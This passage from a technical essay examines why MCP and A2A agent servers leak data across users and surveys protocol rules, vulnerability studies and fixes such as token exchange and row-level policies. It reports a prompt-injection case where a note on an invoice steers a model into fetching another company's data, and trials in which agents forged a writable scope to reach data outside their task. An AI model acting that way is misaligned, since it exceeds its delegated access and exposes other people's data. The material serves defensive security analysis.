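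The specification's section on the confused deputy covers a narrower case than Hardy's. Some MCP servers connect to another company's service under one fixed client name, whichever AI application is calling. Once Ana has approved the MCP server, that service may skip the approval screen the next time, even if the request began with an application she has never approved. The MCP server must therefore ask for her consent to each application separately. This protects Ana from applications she hasn't approved, but it doesn't protect company B from Ana, whose own application made the request with her consent.

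The rules are stricter when users connect another service themselves. Suppose company A keeps its contracts in a document store, and the invoice server needs one of them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server can send Ana to a web page where she authorizes it directly with the document store. The server must not use her MCP token there, and the token the document store issues must never pass through her client. In the suggested pattern, the server checks that the person in the browser is the one who made the request, since otherwise Ben's token could be stored under Ana's name. It then stores the token under Ana's identity and uses it only for her calls, so the document store applies Ana's own access rights.

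These requirements bind only servers that choose to connect in this way. Under a comparable rule in the March 2025 version, servers that relied on another company's sign-in had to keep a secure mapping between that company's tokens and their own, and check that the company's token was still valid before honouring theirs. The current authorization rules have no general requirement of this kind. Even the old rule would not have stopped anybody from connecting to a database with a shared login, because it applied only to servers that had chosen to use another company's sign-in.

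### Four questions about a request

A token can help a server answer four questions. MCP's rules go into less and less detail from the second to the last.

| Question | Answer in Ana's case | What MCP requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | Ana, through her AI application | A valid token, which need not name a person |
| Which server is the token for? | The invoice server | The client must name the server, and the server must check |
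| Which class of operation? | Reading invoices | The server chooses the scopes and their meaning, and should refuse calls that lack them |
| Which object? | Invoices 101, 103 and 105 | "Proper access controls", without further definition |

A program that acts on its own behalf, such as one that sends nightly payment reminders, can get a token that isn't tied to any user. Even when there is a user, the server's code may identify the caller by application instead, as the Python SDK's session check can.

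The rule for accepting a request can be written down exactly. Say that a genuine, unexpired token has user u, audience a and a set of scopes s. A call asks server m to perform operation o on object x, and need(o) is the set of scopes that o requires. The specific checks come to

a = m and need(o) ⊆ s.

Boundary preservation requires something else, namely

(o, x) ∈ D(u).

The variables u and x appear only in the second condition, so a server that applies just the first can't tell Ana from Ben. Gallo's theorem establishes the same point about the server's own credential. OAuth's rules, which MCP adopts by reference, also leave the rest of the policy to each service.

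A developer can adapt some features of MCP to limit which objects a call can reach. The server may determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so it could require `invoices:read:company-a` for one call and `invoices:read:company-b` for another. This would keep tenants apart as long as the authorization server had a record of which users belonged to which company. It would be impractical for individual invoices, because a large customer would need a token with thousands of scopes.

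Developers can also mark a tool argument so that the client copies it into a request header. If `list_invoices` took a company name and the developer marked it, a gateway could use the header to reject Ana's request for company B without reading the message itself. This works only if an argument names the object, so it wouldn't help with the version of `list_invoices` that returned six rows, which takes no arguments.

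The core protocol once had a feature that named particular objects. With *roots*, a client could tell a server which directories on the user's machine were relevant. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes roots as advisory context, though they resembled an access rule. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated them.

The guidance does cover individual objects that a server creates itself, such as reports with a handle. The maintainers recommend storing these under the verified user's identity. They make no equivalent recommendation for invoices in a backend, although the access check would be much the same.

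### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In the procedure above, Ana decides which servers her AI application may use. An optional extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets her employer decide instead through its *identity provider*, the service where staff sign in to all their work software. Raj's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* dates the extension's release to 18 June 2026.

Company A's administrator first approves the invoice server for the finance team. Ana then signs in to her AI application through the identity provider as usual. When the application needs the invoice server, it sends a request to the identity provider instead of showing Ana an approval screen. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy and, if Ana is on the finance team, vouches for her in a short-lived signed statement. The application exchanges this statement for an ordinary access token at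 the invoice server's authorization server.

Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) calls the underlying idea Cross App Access and describes it as shifting authorization from the individual to the organization. This lets an administrator see and change in one place which staff may use which servers. An employee who leaves the company can't get new tokens, though one they already have may work until it expires.

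Of the four questions, the extension mainly addresses who is calling and which server they may call. The identity provider can also limit the scopes, and so the class of operation. The extension can't determine which objects the caller may access, because company A's identity provider has no record of which invoices exist. It does give the accounting company better evidence for treating Ana as company A's employee, since company A's own identity provider vouches for her. But unless the query is restricted, Ana still gets all six invoices.

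### When one agent hands work to another

MCP connects agents to tools. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other, and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent can use A2A to hand a task to an agent that another company runs, without seeing how that agent works or which tools it uses.

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. They used language models to break the specification into 929 statements, 283 of which describe how an exchange moves forward. From those 283, they built a *finite-state machine*, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the permitted moves between them. It had 37 states and 76 moves after they merged duplicates. They then used a language model to search it for sequences of permitted moves that defeat one of the protocol's own security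 goals.

The analysis assumed that every party follows all requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard. Any finding under this assumption is a gap in the rules, because the harm can occur without anyone breaking them.

Five runs produced 17 candidates. Automated checks discarded one, and three of the researchers reviewed the remaining 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected four and found one duplicate, for a precision of 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. That score is only possible if the share found is 100%, presumably because the reviewers judged only flaws the tool had proposed, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the tool missed. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map. It proposed nine flaws in two runs, and all nine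 failed the same checks.

Two of the eleven findings concern access boundaries, and Lotfi and colleagues consider them the most severe. One involves *contexts*, which group related tasks and can hold what an agent has learned during a conversation. Under A2A's rules, a task belongs to the authenticated client that created it, but a context has no owner. Another client that knows a context's identifier can add a task to it and get an answer that draws on the earlier conversation. If Ana's agent and Ben's agent both use the accounting company's agent, Ben might learn what company A is owed, even though his agent correctly signed in as his own.

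The Python SDK's sessions had the same weakness, but its maintainers could fix that bug in a library. A developer can follow every rule here and still introduce the weakness. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and deny everyone else access unless the owner has agreed to share it.

A user's identity can also get lost in a chain of agents. Suppose Ana asks her agent to chase late payments. Her agent passes the job to a debt collection agent, which asks the accounting company's agent for the overdue invoices. A2A establishes identity separately for each connection, and its messages don't name a user. The accounting company's agent can therefore identify the collection agent, but it can't tell whether the request came from Ana or Ben. If it answers, it has to rely on the collection agent's access rights, which may well cover all six invoices if that agent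 works for both companies.

Requests for permission lose the same information on the way back. If the accounting company's agent needs a further credential, its request travels up the chain to Ana and appears to come from her own agent. She can't tell which agent requested the credential, and the protocol doesn't stop an agent in the middle from keeping the credential she sends. The proposed fix is a signed record of who started the task and which agents have handled it, along with credentials that only the intended recipient can use.

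The researchers wrote formal models of both findings and checked them with a program, which found a counterexample with A2A's existing protections and none with the proposed additions. They reported both findings to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on the specification. The study examined the protocol's rules, not deployed agents, so it can't show how common the problems are in practice. Developers can already give contexts an owner, but no single developer can repair the chain, because every agent in it has to pass the record on.

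### How much a general protocol could require

There is good reason to leave access rules for data such as invoices out of a protocol like MCP, since backends control access in different ways. The accounting company decides access by employer, Kubernetes by roles within a cluster, and a document store by who has shared what with whom. A protocol that described all of these would need a policy language as complicated as the backends put together. Each server would also hold a second copy of its backend's rules, and the copies would stop matching when somebody changed only one. HTTP has divided the work in the same way for decades. It defines a status code for "forbidden" and leaves each website to decide who can access what.

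Tabata's account of MCP fits this view. Tabata treats MCP authorization as established OAuth practice applied to agents, and advises organizations to extend the identity systems they already run. On this view, an operator who wants row-level rules should use a database or application that has them.

The argument is convincing for objects that belong to a backend but weaker for objects that the protocol defines. A2A already ties tasks to their creators, and it could do the same for contexts without any accounting-specific rules.

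The argument also doesn't justify leaving the caller's identity out of the protocol once a request leaves the MCP server. A backend can apply its policy to Ana only if it can identify the request as hers. MCP could require servers to pass on her identity and still leave the policy entirely to the backend. Lotfi and colleagues argue for a similar requirement in A2A. They want the identity behind a task to be "protocol-defined rather than implementation-specific", because it is preserved only if every participant passes it on. For MCP, such a rule might require a server acting for a signed-in user either to send the backend a verifiable identity for that user or to enforce the user's access rights itself.

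This requirement would be hard to write. Ana may have no login in the database, because only the web application that normally stands in front of it has one. Some servers properly act on their own behalf, as in the March 2025 specification's example of an agent that checks a shop's stock. The client can't see what the server sends to the backend, so inspecting MCP messages would never reveal a violation. A server can also receive an identity without using it, as `get_invoice_tool` did.

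Even so, the rule about identity would require developers to decide whose rights the database applies before their server could comply. They can now avoid that decision, because a server that checks tokens perfectly and then queries the database as `invoice_server` for every user meets every specific requirement in MCP's authorization rules.

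## Why the boundary is lost and where the fault lies

A server can meet every specific authorization rule in MCP and still fail to enforce Ana's access boundary, so the rules may be to blame. Researchers and vendors have also blamed careless code, powerful shared credentials and the language model. Each diagnosis leads to a different fix, so it matters which ones fit the cases.

### The protocol leaves the last step open

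The argument against the protocol runs as follows:

1. Ana's boundary holds only if some component applies her rights to each invoice.
2. MCP does not give this job to any particular component.
3. Developers often leave a job undone when no rule assigns it to them.
4. The protocol is therefore at fault when Ana receives company B's invoices.

Akamai makes a similar argument after reviewing about 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers had expected the servers to share a security baseline but found wide variation. They attribute this to the protocol, which leaves developers to decide how a server stores credentials and what privileges it holds in the backend.

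This fits Ana's six invoices and mcp-pinot, whose developers could leave authentication off by default and still comply with MCP. It doesn't fit NocoDB, whose developers already had a rule that users may manage only their own tokens, but applied it to API tokens and not to MCP tokens. An ownership check required by the specification would have repeated a rule they already had.

It is less clear where the fault lies for the session flaws. The proposal to remove sessions from MCP was made mainly for reasons other than these flaws, and the worst Terraform flaw arose in the mode that had no sessions. *The Architectural Failure Behind the MCP Session Isolation Crisis* (Hayes, 2026), an apparently machine-written analysis, nevertheless treats the removal as an admission that the old design was at fault.

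In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from Akamai's on much the same facts. They agree that MCP doesn't specify whose requests a stored authorization should cover, but they blame the developers who fail to tie it to a caller. They and Akamai disagree about whether the protocol's omission counts as a fault. The omission is easier to call a fault in MCP than in HTTP because, although both leave access rules to each service, only MCP forbids the simplest way of passing on a user's identity.

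Another approach is to ask who could fix the problem. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) sort ten MCP risks by the layer best placed to deal with each: the server, a gateway or the protocol. Their criteria include whether a unit test can prove that a control works and whether anyone can get around it without exploiting a bug. They assign insufficient authentication and authorization to the server, with high confidence, and assign three risks concerning what enters the model's context to the protocol. By this standard, Ana's invoices are the server developer's responsibility. Krakauer and Schaad maintain that the sorting comes out the same whoever does it, but they report no trial with a second analyst and tested it on only one product, a file-transfer server. The layer best placed to fix a problem also may not be the one that caused it.

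### Old errors in new code

A second view is that the problem needs little explanation. Programmers have made the same authorization mistakes in web applications for decades. MCP servers are new and often written in a hurry, so they contain these mistakes too.

The advisories give this view some support. They classify flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types. The classes below come from two OSV advisories on NocoDB, one on tokens and one on attachments; OSV's *CVE-2026-16498* (2026) and *CVE-2026-16496* (2026) on Terraform; and Eventus Security's *n8n-MCP Vulnerability Exposes Tenant Credentials*.

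| Flaw | Class | Name in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| NocoDB, MCP tokens and attachments | CWE-639 | Authorization bypass through user-controlled key |
| Terraform, stateless mode | CWE-488 | Exposure of data element to wrong session |
| Terraform, stateful mode | CWE-384 | Session fixation |
| n8n-MCP, operator's key | CWE-284 | Improper access control |

All these classes are older than MCP. The catalogue even lists the confused deputy, as CWE-441. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk framework for open-source MCP servers, includes CWE-441 among the 51 classes it maps to the protocol. But the classes are broad, so an advisory's author can nearly always find one that fits.

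Finding the same bug in a part of the same product that agents don't use would be stronger evidence. VulDB's *HashiCorp Terraform Enterprise up to 1.0.2/1.1.0 authorization* (2025) comes close. It records an incorrect-authorization flaw (CWE-863) in a Terraform product that isn't an MCP server. The error isn't the same, but it shows that HashiCorp makes errors of this general kind even without agents.

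NocoDB and mcp-memory-service allow a closer comparison between the MCP side and the older interface. The mistakes in both products were ordinary, but they occurred only on the MCP side. This may be because people have had more time to find bugs in the older interface. A search that starts from MCP advisories will also find products in which the MCP side failed and miss those in which only the web side did.

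The evidence on haste is thin. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, searched 19,000 open-source repositories for signs of AI-written code, such as emoji and excessive error handling. They found such signs in 42.6% of the 68 repositories where they had confirmed an exploitable flaw, compared with an estimated minimum of 20% overall. But that estimate is deliberately low, and one of the signs, unused imports, appeared in half of all the repositories. The contributor records show the opposite pattern, with AI bots active in only 3% of the flawed repositories, compared with 8.3% of the whole collection.

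Ordinary errors also come in several kinds. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) assigns one or more root causes to each of 24 confirmed MCP flaws disclosed up to February 2026. Eighteen involved poor input checking, four inadequate access control, and three gaps in the protocol. The protocol gaps let a web page reach a server on the user's own machine or let a crafted input slow the software down, and none of them concerned whose rights a backend applies.

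This view doesn't explain Ana's six invoices, where every line of code does what its author intended, or the Supabase demonstration, where the database and the server both worked as documented.

### One credential for everyone

To give each user their own rights, the accounting company needs to represent every user in the database and select the correct user on each call. A single login takes minutes to create, works for everybody on the first attempt, and causes no visible trouble with its excess rights, so people who set up servers tend to choose the single login.

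Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, attributes the habit of running servers without authentication to MCP's early design rather than to negligence. MCP's designers first planned for servers on the user's own machine, where the operating system keeps other people out. Network access came later, and according to Padilla the easiest way to set up a network server still leaves authentication off. The same history helps explain the shared credential. If Ana runs the invoice server on her laptop with her own database login, L(Ana) equals D(Ana) and nothing is wrong. If a colleague copies the program and its settings to a shared machine, Ben gets Ana's invoices even though the code is unchanged. n8n-MCP's fallback to the operator's key was likewise safe only with a single user.

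*Systematization of Knowledge* adds that many vendors leave hardening MCP systems to integrators or end users, who may not know it is their job.

Data on credentials are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, examined about 5,200 open-source servers for the security company Astrix. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys. NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP server security and the governance gap teams are missing*, a summary of the same study, puts the share using OAuth at 8.5%. But a long-lived key isn't necessarily shared, and Ana's personal API key, on her own laptop, gives her agent only the rights she has.

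Ordinary web applications are the main evidence against this explanation. Many connect to their database through a single login that can read everything, yet users see only their own records because the application's code selects which records to return. A shared credential therefore doesn't remove a boundary by itself, but it means the database won't catch the mistake when the code omits a check. A boundary can also be lost without a shared credential. Each of Terraform's customers sent a separate token, and the server still mixed them up.

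### A caller that chooses its own arguments

Some researchers think agents break an assumption that older access checks relied on. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, set out the argument most precisely. Many services let a caller name a tenant and then check that the caller may access it. This is sufficient if the caller is a conventional program, because its code determines which tenant it names. A language model chooses the tenant on the basis of everything in its context, which may include text from strangers. If E(p) is the set of tenants that principal p may access, someone who can steer the model can reach

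Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p),

which is everything p may read, whatever p's task was.

Suppose Cleo is a bookkeeper who works for both company A and company B. She asks her agent to summarise company A's invoices, and a note on one of them misleads the model into requesting company B's. The server confirms that Cleo may read company B's invoices and returns them.

Baig and colleagues tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41, the model had a plausible pretext for reading data outside its scope. It tried in 26 of these, and a server that correctly validated the tenant still allowed all 26 attempts. After the researchers removed the tenant argument from the tool, no tool call could express such a request. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent bypassed the interface by forging its scope, which was stored where the agent could write.

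Cleo's access boundary stays intact, because D(Cleo) includes company B's invoices, but she loses control over what she delegated. An access boundary fails only if the data then reaches someone with no right to it, as in the Supabase demonstration. The model's freedom to choose arguments therefore explains this loss of control better than it explains most of the published cases of lost access boundaries.

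Agents also put more steps between a request and its effect. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional application ties authorization to a user, a route, an object or a transaction. An agent may put planning, retrieved documents and other agents between Ana's question and the database query, and any of these handovers can lose her identity, as in a chain of A2A agents. Huang and colleagues go further, arguing that servers reuse stored authorizations because nobody can rely on a model to pass on the user's identity. Their argument is unconvincing for remote servers that use tokens, because the client attaches Ana's token to each request and the model never has to handle it.

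An agent also bypasses the web page, which may be the only thing hiding some of the data. Suppose the accounting service's internal API sent all six invoices to Ana's browser, but the web page displayed only three. Her boundary was already lost, because she could have found the others with the browser's developer tools, though she probably would never have looked. An agent that calls the same API reads all six and adds them up for her. The agent didn't create the fault, but it exposes in daily work what only a curious user would have found before. Obot is the nearest published case, because its web interface hid servers that could still be reached through its connection route.

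*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls manipulation through text "a structurally new attack class with no direct equivalent in classical software security". Hardy's compiler is at least a close parallel, because a user's input led it to use its authority on the wrong file. What is new is that ordinary prose can do this, and that the same prose may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

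Krakauer and Schaad blame the protocol, MCP, for carrying data and instructions together. They describe a developer who tried to label the origin of each piece of content but failed because nothing in MCP recognises such labels. Baig and colleagues locate the problem in the model, which takes in instructions and data through the same channel. The second account is more convincing, because even if MCP carried perfect labels, the model would still have to follow them.

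### Changing one thing at a time

These explanations are easier to compare if we imagine changing one condition in each case and ask whether the boundary would still have been lost. In the table, a "broad credential" is one with more rights than the current user.

| Case | MCP requires servers to apply the user's own rights | The code has no errors | The layer has no broad credential | A fixed script replaces the model |
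|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's six invoices | Prevented, if the developer complies | Still happens | Prevented | Still happens |
| Supabase ticket | Still happens | Still happens | Still happens | Prevented |
| mcp-pinot | Prevented, if the developer complies | Depends on whether an open default is an error | Prevented | Still happens |
| Terraform, stateless mode | Still happens | Prevented | Still happens | Still happens |
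| n8n-MCP, operator's key | Still happens | Prevented | Prevented | Still happens |
| NocoDB, attachments | Still happens | Prevented | Still happens | Still happens |

A new rule would not have helped with Terraform or n8n-MCP, because their developers already meant to apply each customer's rights. The Supabase row has three failures because the developer who asked about the tickets could read the private table anyway.

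No single change prevents every loss of an access boundary. For most of the published flaws, whoever wrote the integration layer is at fault. For Ana's invoices, the fault lies mainly with whoever chose the login, and partly with the protocol, which makes that choice easy and includes no check on it. Only the Supabase ticket failure requires a language model, although a model can make the other failures more frequent or more harmful.

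### How common the problem is

Nobody has measured how often layers lose access boundaries. Measuring this would require comparing what real users can get through a layer with what they can get directly from the backend, using accounts on both. Existing studies measure things that are easier to observe.

Missing authentication is the easiest fault to measure because an outsider can detect it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find candidates, then sent each one an MCP greeting. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer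 database with more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' study. Padilla later calls the 380 servers "unauthenticated", but some were protected by a fixed token or an API key. In the only scan for which Padilla reports how many servers required no credential at all, 106 of 464 (23%) required none. Such counts can go out of date quickly, since 41.6% of those 464 servers were gone three days later.

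News reports can blur the distinction too. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) describes a finding by the security company Bitsight that roughly 1,000 exposed servers had "no authorization controls". An outside scan can most easily detect that a server lets anyone connect, but it can't show whether a server that requires a login then returns the rows Ana is allowed to see.

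Researchers have to look inside a server to study its authorization. Huang and colleagues analysed the code of 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their tool traces the path from each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file, and looks for a check that applies to the current caller. When the code left this unclear, they ran the server. They judged 2,846 servers (46.4%) insecure. In a manual evaluation, the tool found 90% to 92% of the actual authorization checks or failures, with a false positive rate of 4% to 5%.

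The breakdown lists 1,279 servers with a tool that makes no check, 242 that check once and reuse the answer, and 1,639 whose checks are partial or inconsistent. These groups total 3,160, more than the 2,846 insecure servers, so some servers must belong to more than one group. Another 2,554 servers are listed as secure, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 unaccounted for. If the analysis tool never classified those, the insecure share is 53% of the classified servers instead of 46.4% of all servers.

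Neither percentage measures how often boundaries are lost, because many open-source servers run on one person's machine with that person's credential, where a missing check may give nobody extra access.

Other large studies cover only part of the question. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on OX Security's analysis of 15,465 servers from three public registries. Nearly 16% of 5,095 hostnames led to machines outside the United States, and over 2% no longer led anywhere, but the article doesn't give a count of servers missing authentication or authorization. It also mentions a June 2025 Backslash Security study of 7,000 servers, which found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network and about 70 with severe flaws, including excessive permissions.

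Akamai published flaws in three of the roughly 300 servers it reviewed, all three for database products, but gave no overall rate of flaws. The Apache Doris server authenticated its users and assigned each a clearance level, but it did not check one argument, so a caller could inject SQL commands. The Pinot and Alibaba servers accepted callers without authentication. The Alibaba server could reveal table names and structures, and Alibaba declined to fix it.

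Oliveira and Fiser left missing authentication and authorization out of their survey because most MCP servers are "known for not implementing" them at the server level. Their AI agent first flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. A stricter agent and then human reviewers checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and confirmed 93, or 4.1%. Oliveira and Fiser apply this percentage to 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 are exploitable. But the 4.1% is a share of suspected flaws, not of repositories, and applying it to the 15,000 suspected flaws gives a little over 600 real ones.

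### What the advisories leave out

An advisory shows that a flaw existed, but rarely whether anyone used it to take data. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16496* (2026) lists the exploitation status of the stateful Terraform flaw as "none", but this entry dates from within three hours of publication. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16498* (2026) shows that the stateless flaw isn't on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Such entries are weak evidence of safety when the wrong user's request looks normal in every log.

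The record also depends on which companies look for flaws and publish what they find. HashiCorp, runZero and Asana each found at least one of their own flaws, so a company that audits its code and reports the results will appear more often than one that does neither. It can also be unclear who found a flaw. Corgea's copy of the advisory on NocoDB's tokens credits an outside research group, while the official CVE record lists the manner of discovery as "unknown".

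Open-source projects are over-represented because anyone can read their code, and most of the large code surveys sample only them. Internet scans reach some commercial services but not companies' internal networks, where one would expect to find many shared servers with a single powerful login.

Ana's case would probably never become an advisory, because the mistake is one company's choice of login, which no software update can fix. There are exceptions, such as the exposed customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, which received a CVE number. But vulnerability databases mostly catalogue defects in products that many people install, so they will contain many more coding errors than badly chosen credentials, regardless of which exposes more data.

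## Carrying the user's identity through to the backend

The accounting company can correct its choice of login without a patch or a new version of MCP. Its invoice server already identifies Ana when it checks her token. The server still has to pass her identity to whatever enforces the rule about invoices, in a form that the backend can trust and the model can't change. Developers have published several ways to do this, which differ mostly in what the backend must support.

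### A separate grant for each user

Suppose the backend is the accounting application's web API, which accepts OAuth tokens. The invoice server can get a separate token for each user, much as in company A's document store example. The first time Ana's agent calls `list_invoices`, she signs in to the accounting application and approves the server's access. On each later call, the server checks her MCP token, then calls the API with the API token stored under her name. The API applies her rights and returns invoices 101, 103 and 105.

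Ben gets his own token the same way. The server needs no account with wider rights, so if it can't find a caller's token, the call fails. It also needs no rule about companies. L(Ana) stays inside D(Ana) as long as the server looks up the right token, and this kind of lookup went wrong in Terraform's server.

The server's token store is an attractive target because it holds working access for every customer. Tokens can also leak from the client. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps the user's token and gives the client only an opaque session handle. The gateway looks up the token on each call and can renew it without asking Ana to sign in again. But anyone who presents the handle gets Ana's rights, so the client has to protect it as carefully as a token.

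### Trading one token for another

A server can often avoid the second sign-in through *token exchange*, which a standard called RFC 8693 defines. A program presents a token it already has to an authorization server and gets back one for a different audience. Kumar and colleagues use this when an agent acts for a person. With the invoice server in the place of their gateway, it works as follows:

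1. Ana signs in, and her assistant gets a token that names her as the user and the assistant as the audience.
2. The assistant sends this token to the authorization server and asks for one it can use at the invoice server.
3. The authorization server checks that the first token is genuine and was meant for this assistant, then issues the second.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.accounts.example",
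  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://mcp.accounts.example",
  "act": { "sub": "ana-assistant" }
}
```

The `sub` entry names the user, and `act`, short for actor, names the program acting for her. According to Kumar and colleagues, the most common misconfiguration is in step 3, when an administrator configures the authorization server to require the target's address in the first token's audience. Correct requests then fail because that token was issued for the assistant.

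The invoice server can make another exchange to get a token for the accounting API. That token still has `ana` under `sub`, so the API can apply her rights. Its `act` entry gains a level recording that the invoice server acted after the assistant. In a chain of agents, each exchange adds another level. If every agent in the debt collection chain performed the exchange, the token would record whether Ana or Ben started the task, which A2A does not. The authorization server must also support token exchange. At Kumar and colleagues' company, the identity team had to switch the feature on because they had never needed it before.

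Neo4j's *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control* recommends passing the token from the company's identity provider unchanged to the database, which then applies its own access rules. Ana would also get the right three invoices this way. But if her token was issued for the MCP server, forwarding it to the database is the token passthrough that MCP forbids, and token exchange returns the same rows without breaking that rule.

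### A user name that lasts for one transaction

Many servers reach their database through a pool of connections that all use one login. The server opens these connections before it can tell who will need them, so the login can't be Ana's. It can, however, attach her name to a connection for the length of one transaction. The accounting company would add a policy for `invoice_server` that reads this name:

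```sql
CREATE POLICY company_via_server ON invoices
  FOR SELECT TO invoice_server
  USING (company = (SELECT company FROM staff
         WHERE login = current_setting('app.user', true)));
```

When Ana's agent calls `list_invoices`, the server takes `ana` from the `sub` entry of her verified token and runs this:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.user', 'ana', true);
SELECT * FROM invoices;
COMMIT;
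```

The policy looks up Ana's company, and the query returns invoices 101, 103 and 105. This works only if `invoice_server` is an ordinary login that PostgreSQL doesn't exempt from row policies. If the server doesn't set the name, the lookup matches no user and the query returns no rows, so someone will soon report the missing invoices.

The policy needs the words `TO invoice_server` because any login can set a value such as `app.user`. If the policy also covered Ana's own login, she could connect to the database directly, set the value to `ben`, and read company B's invoices. The value reliably identifies the user only because the invoice server alone connects as `invoice_server` and checks the token first.

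The name can't come from the model for the same reason. If `list_invoices` took a user name as an argument and the server copied it into the setting, the model would control whose invoices were fetched, and a misleading note on an invoice could lead it to fetch Ben's. Leaving out the argument prevents this if the tool runs fixed SQL, but if the model writes the SQL, it could still change the setting. In the trials by Baig and colleagues, agents forged their scope when it was stored where they could write. If a server lets the model write SQL, the database itself needs to authenticate Ana.

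The third argument of `set_config`, here `true`, makes the value expire with the transaction. With `false`, it stays on the connection:

| On one pooled connection | Value lasts for the session | Value lasts for the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| The server sets `ana` and runs her query | Ana gets her 3 invoices | Ana gets her 3 invoices |
| The connection goes back to the pool | Still set to `ana` | No longer set |
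| Ben calls a newer tool whose author forgot to set the name | Ben gets Ana's 3 invoices | Ben gets nothing |

A developer who always sets the name will see no difference between the two columns, so ordinary testing may not reveal the mistake.

Supabase's row policies can read a user's identity in a similar way. Supabase's *Token Security and Row Level Security* shows policies that read entries from the caller's token. It also explains how to test them by putting a made-up token's contents into a database setting, running a query, and then resetting the setting.

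### Oracle's MCP servers

Oracle offers a managed version of this design. Jeff Smith introduced it in a May blog post, *Who is using your Oracle data (AI!), and how to secure it!* (thatjeffsmith, 2026), which opens with the problem of many people and their agents sharing one database connection. Oracle's cloud service for MCP passes the identity from the caller's OAuth token into the database session, where SQL can read it with `SYS_CONTEXT`. Smith demonstrates this with a small tool named "Who", which returns the user, the client application and other details the database holds about the caller.

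Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* documents this for custom SQL tools and SQL reports. A developer writes the SQL for both in advance, so the model can't change the identity after the server sets it and before the query reads it. Smith suggests that companies use custom tools if they don't want to offer the built-in tool that runs SQL from the model.

In a worked example from Oracle, three people ask the same question about three expense claims through the same tool. Alice, an employee, may see her own claim. Bob, a manager, may see the two awaiting his approval, and a finance user may see all three. A function attached to the table looks up the caller's role and returns the condition that each row must meet. If the caller has no role, no row can meet the condition. A view also hides bank account numbers from everyone but the finance user. If the accounting company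 looked up `staff` in the same way, Ana would get her three invoices.

All three people share one database user, as Ana and Ben would share `invoice_server`. But Oracle's server also obtains a database token on behalf of each person, so the database has evidence of who signed in besides the name the server passes.

The example's row rule reads a value that the MCP route sets but other routes may not. Oracle mentions that the value can be empty when someone runs SQL in its web worksheet. Alice would then match no role and see no claims, even though she had signed in as herself. This is safe, but a company with users on both routes needs a rule that covers both. For another of Oracle's MCP servers, *MCP Server Concepts* warns against basing security decisions on the session's user, because that isn't the customer's own database user. Oracle says a customer who already has row policies has to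 add another that reads the MCP caller's identity. Ana's original policy, which reads the database login, would need a second policy like this alongside it, and someone would have to update both whenever the rule changes.

Oracle's newer Deep Data Security feature relies less on the server to report the user's identity correctly. According to Oracle, the database itself validates the token sent with each SQL execution and takes the user's identity and roles from it. Oracle says this also works with pooled connections if the application or its database driver attaches the user's security context before the SQL runs.

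In *ORDS MCP with Deep Data Security for Row and Column Access*, Swanson (2026) sets up the feature on a single computer with two users, one in a US sales role and one in a Canadian sales role. Both run the same query on a customer table. The US user gets four rows with the email addresses blanked out, and the Canadian user gets two rows with the addresses visible. These rules depend on the role, so two people in US sales would get the same four rows. The accounting company could use such rules to separate its customer companies by giving each one its own role, but to hide payroll from Ana and show it to her manager, it would also have to give the two of them different roles.

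### Supabase's server for an application's own users

Supabase promised in 2025 that a server for an application's own users would respect existing row policies. The package it has published uses a key supplied by the operator, which, according to Supabase's sample code, can be a public key, a service role key or a user's token. The package would return only Ana's three invoices if given her token, but all six if given the service role key, so whether the row policies apply depends on which key the operator configures.

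In October 2026 Supabase came closer to what it had promised by releasing server code that developers copy into their own project. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes how the code verifies the caller's token, creates a database client that acts as that user, and passes the client to each tool. The sample tool requests unfinished tasks without specifying a user, and the row policies limit the result to the caller's own tasks. If `list_invoices` were written this way, it would select everything from the table, and the row policies would limit Ana's result to three rows.

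The tools don't need the service role key, though a developer who owns the code can still add a tool that uses it. Barroso and colleagues also advise that if the application checks approval before paying an expense, the MCP tool should call the same function so that both apply the same check.

### A gateway in front of every server

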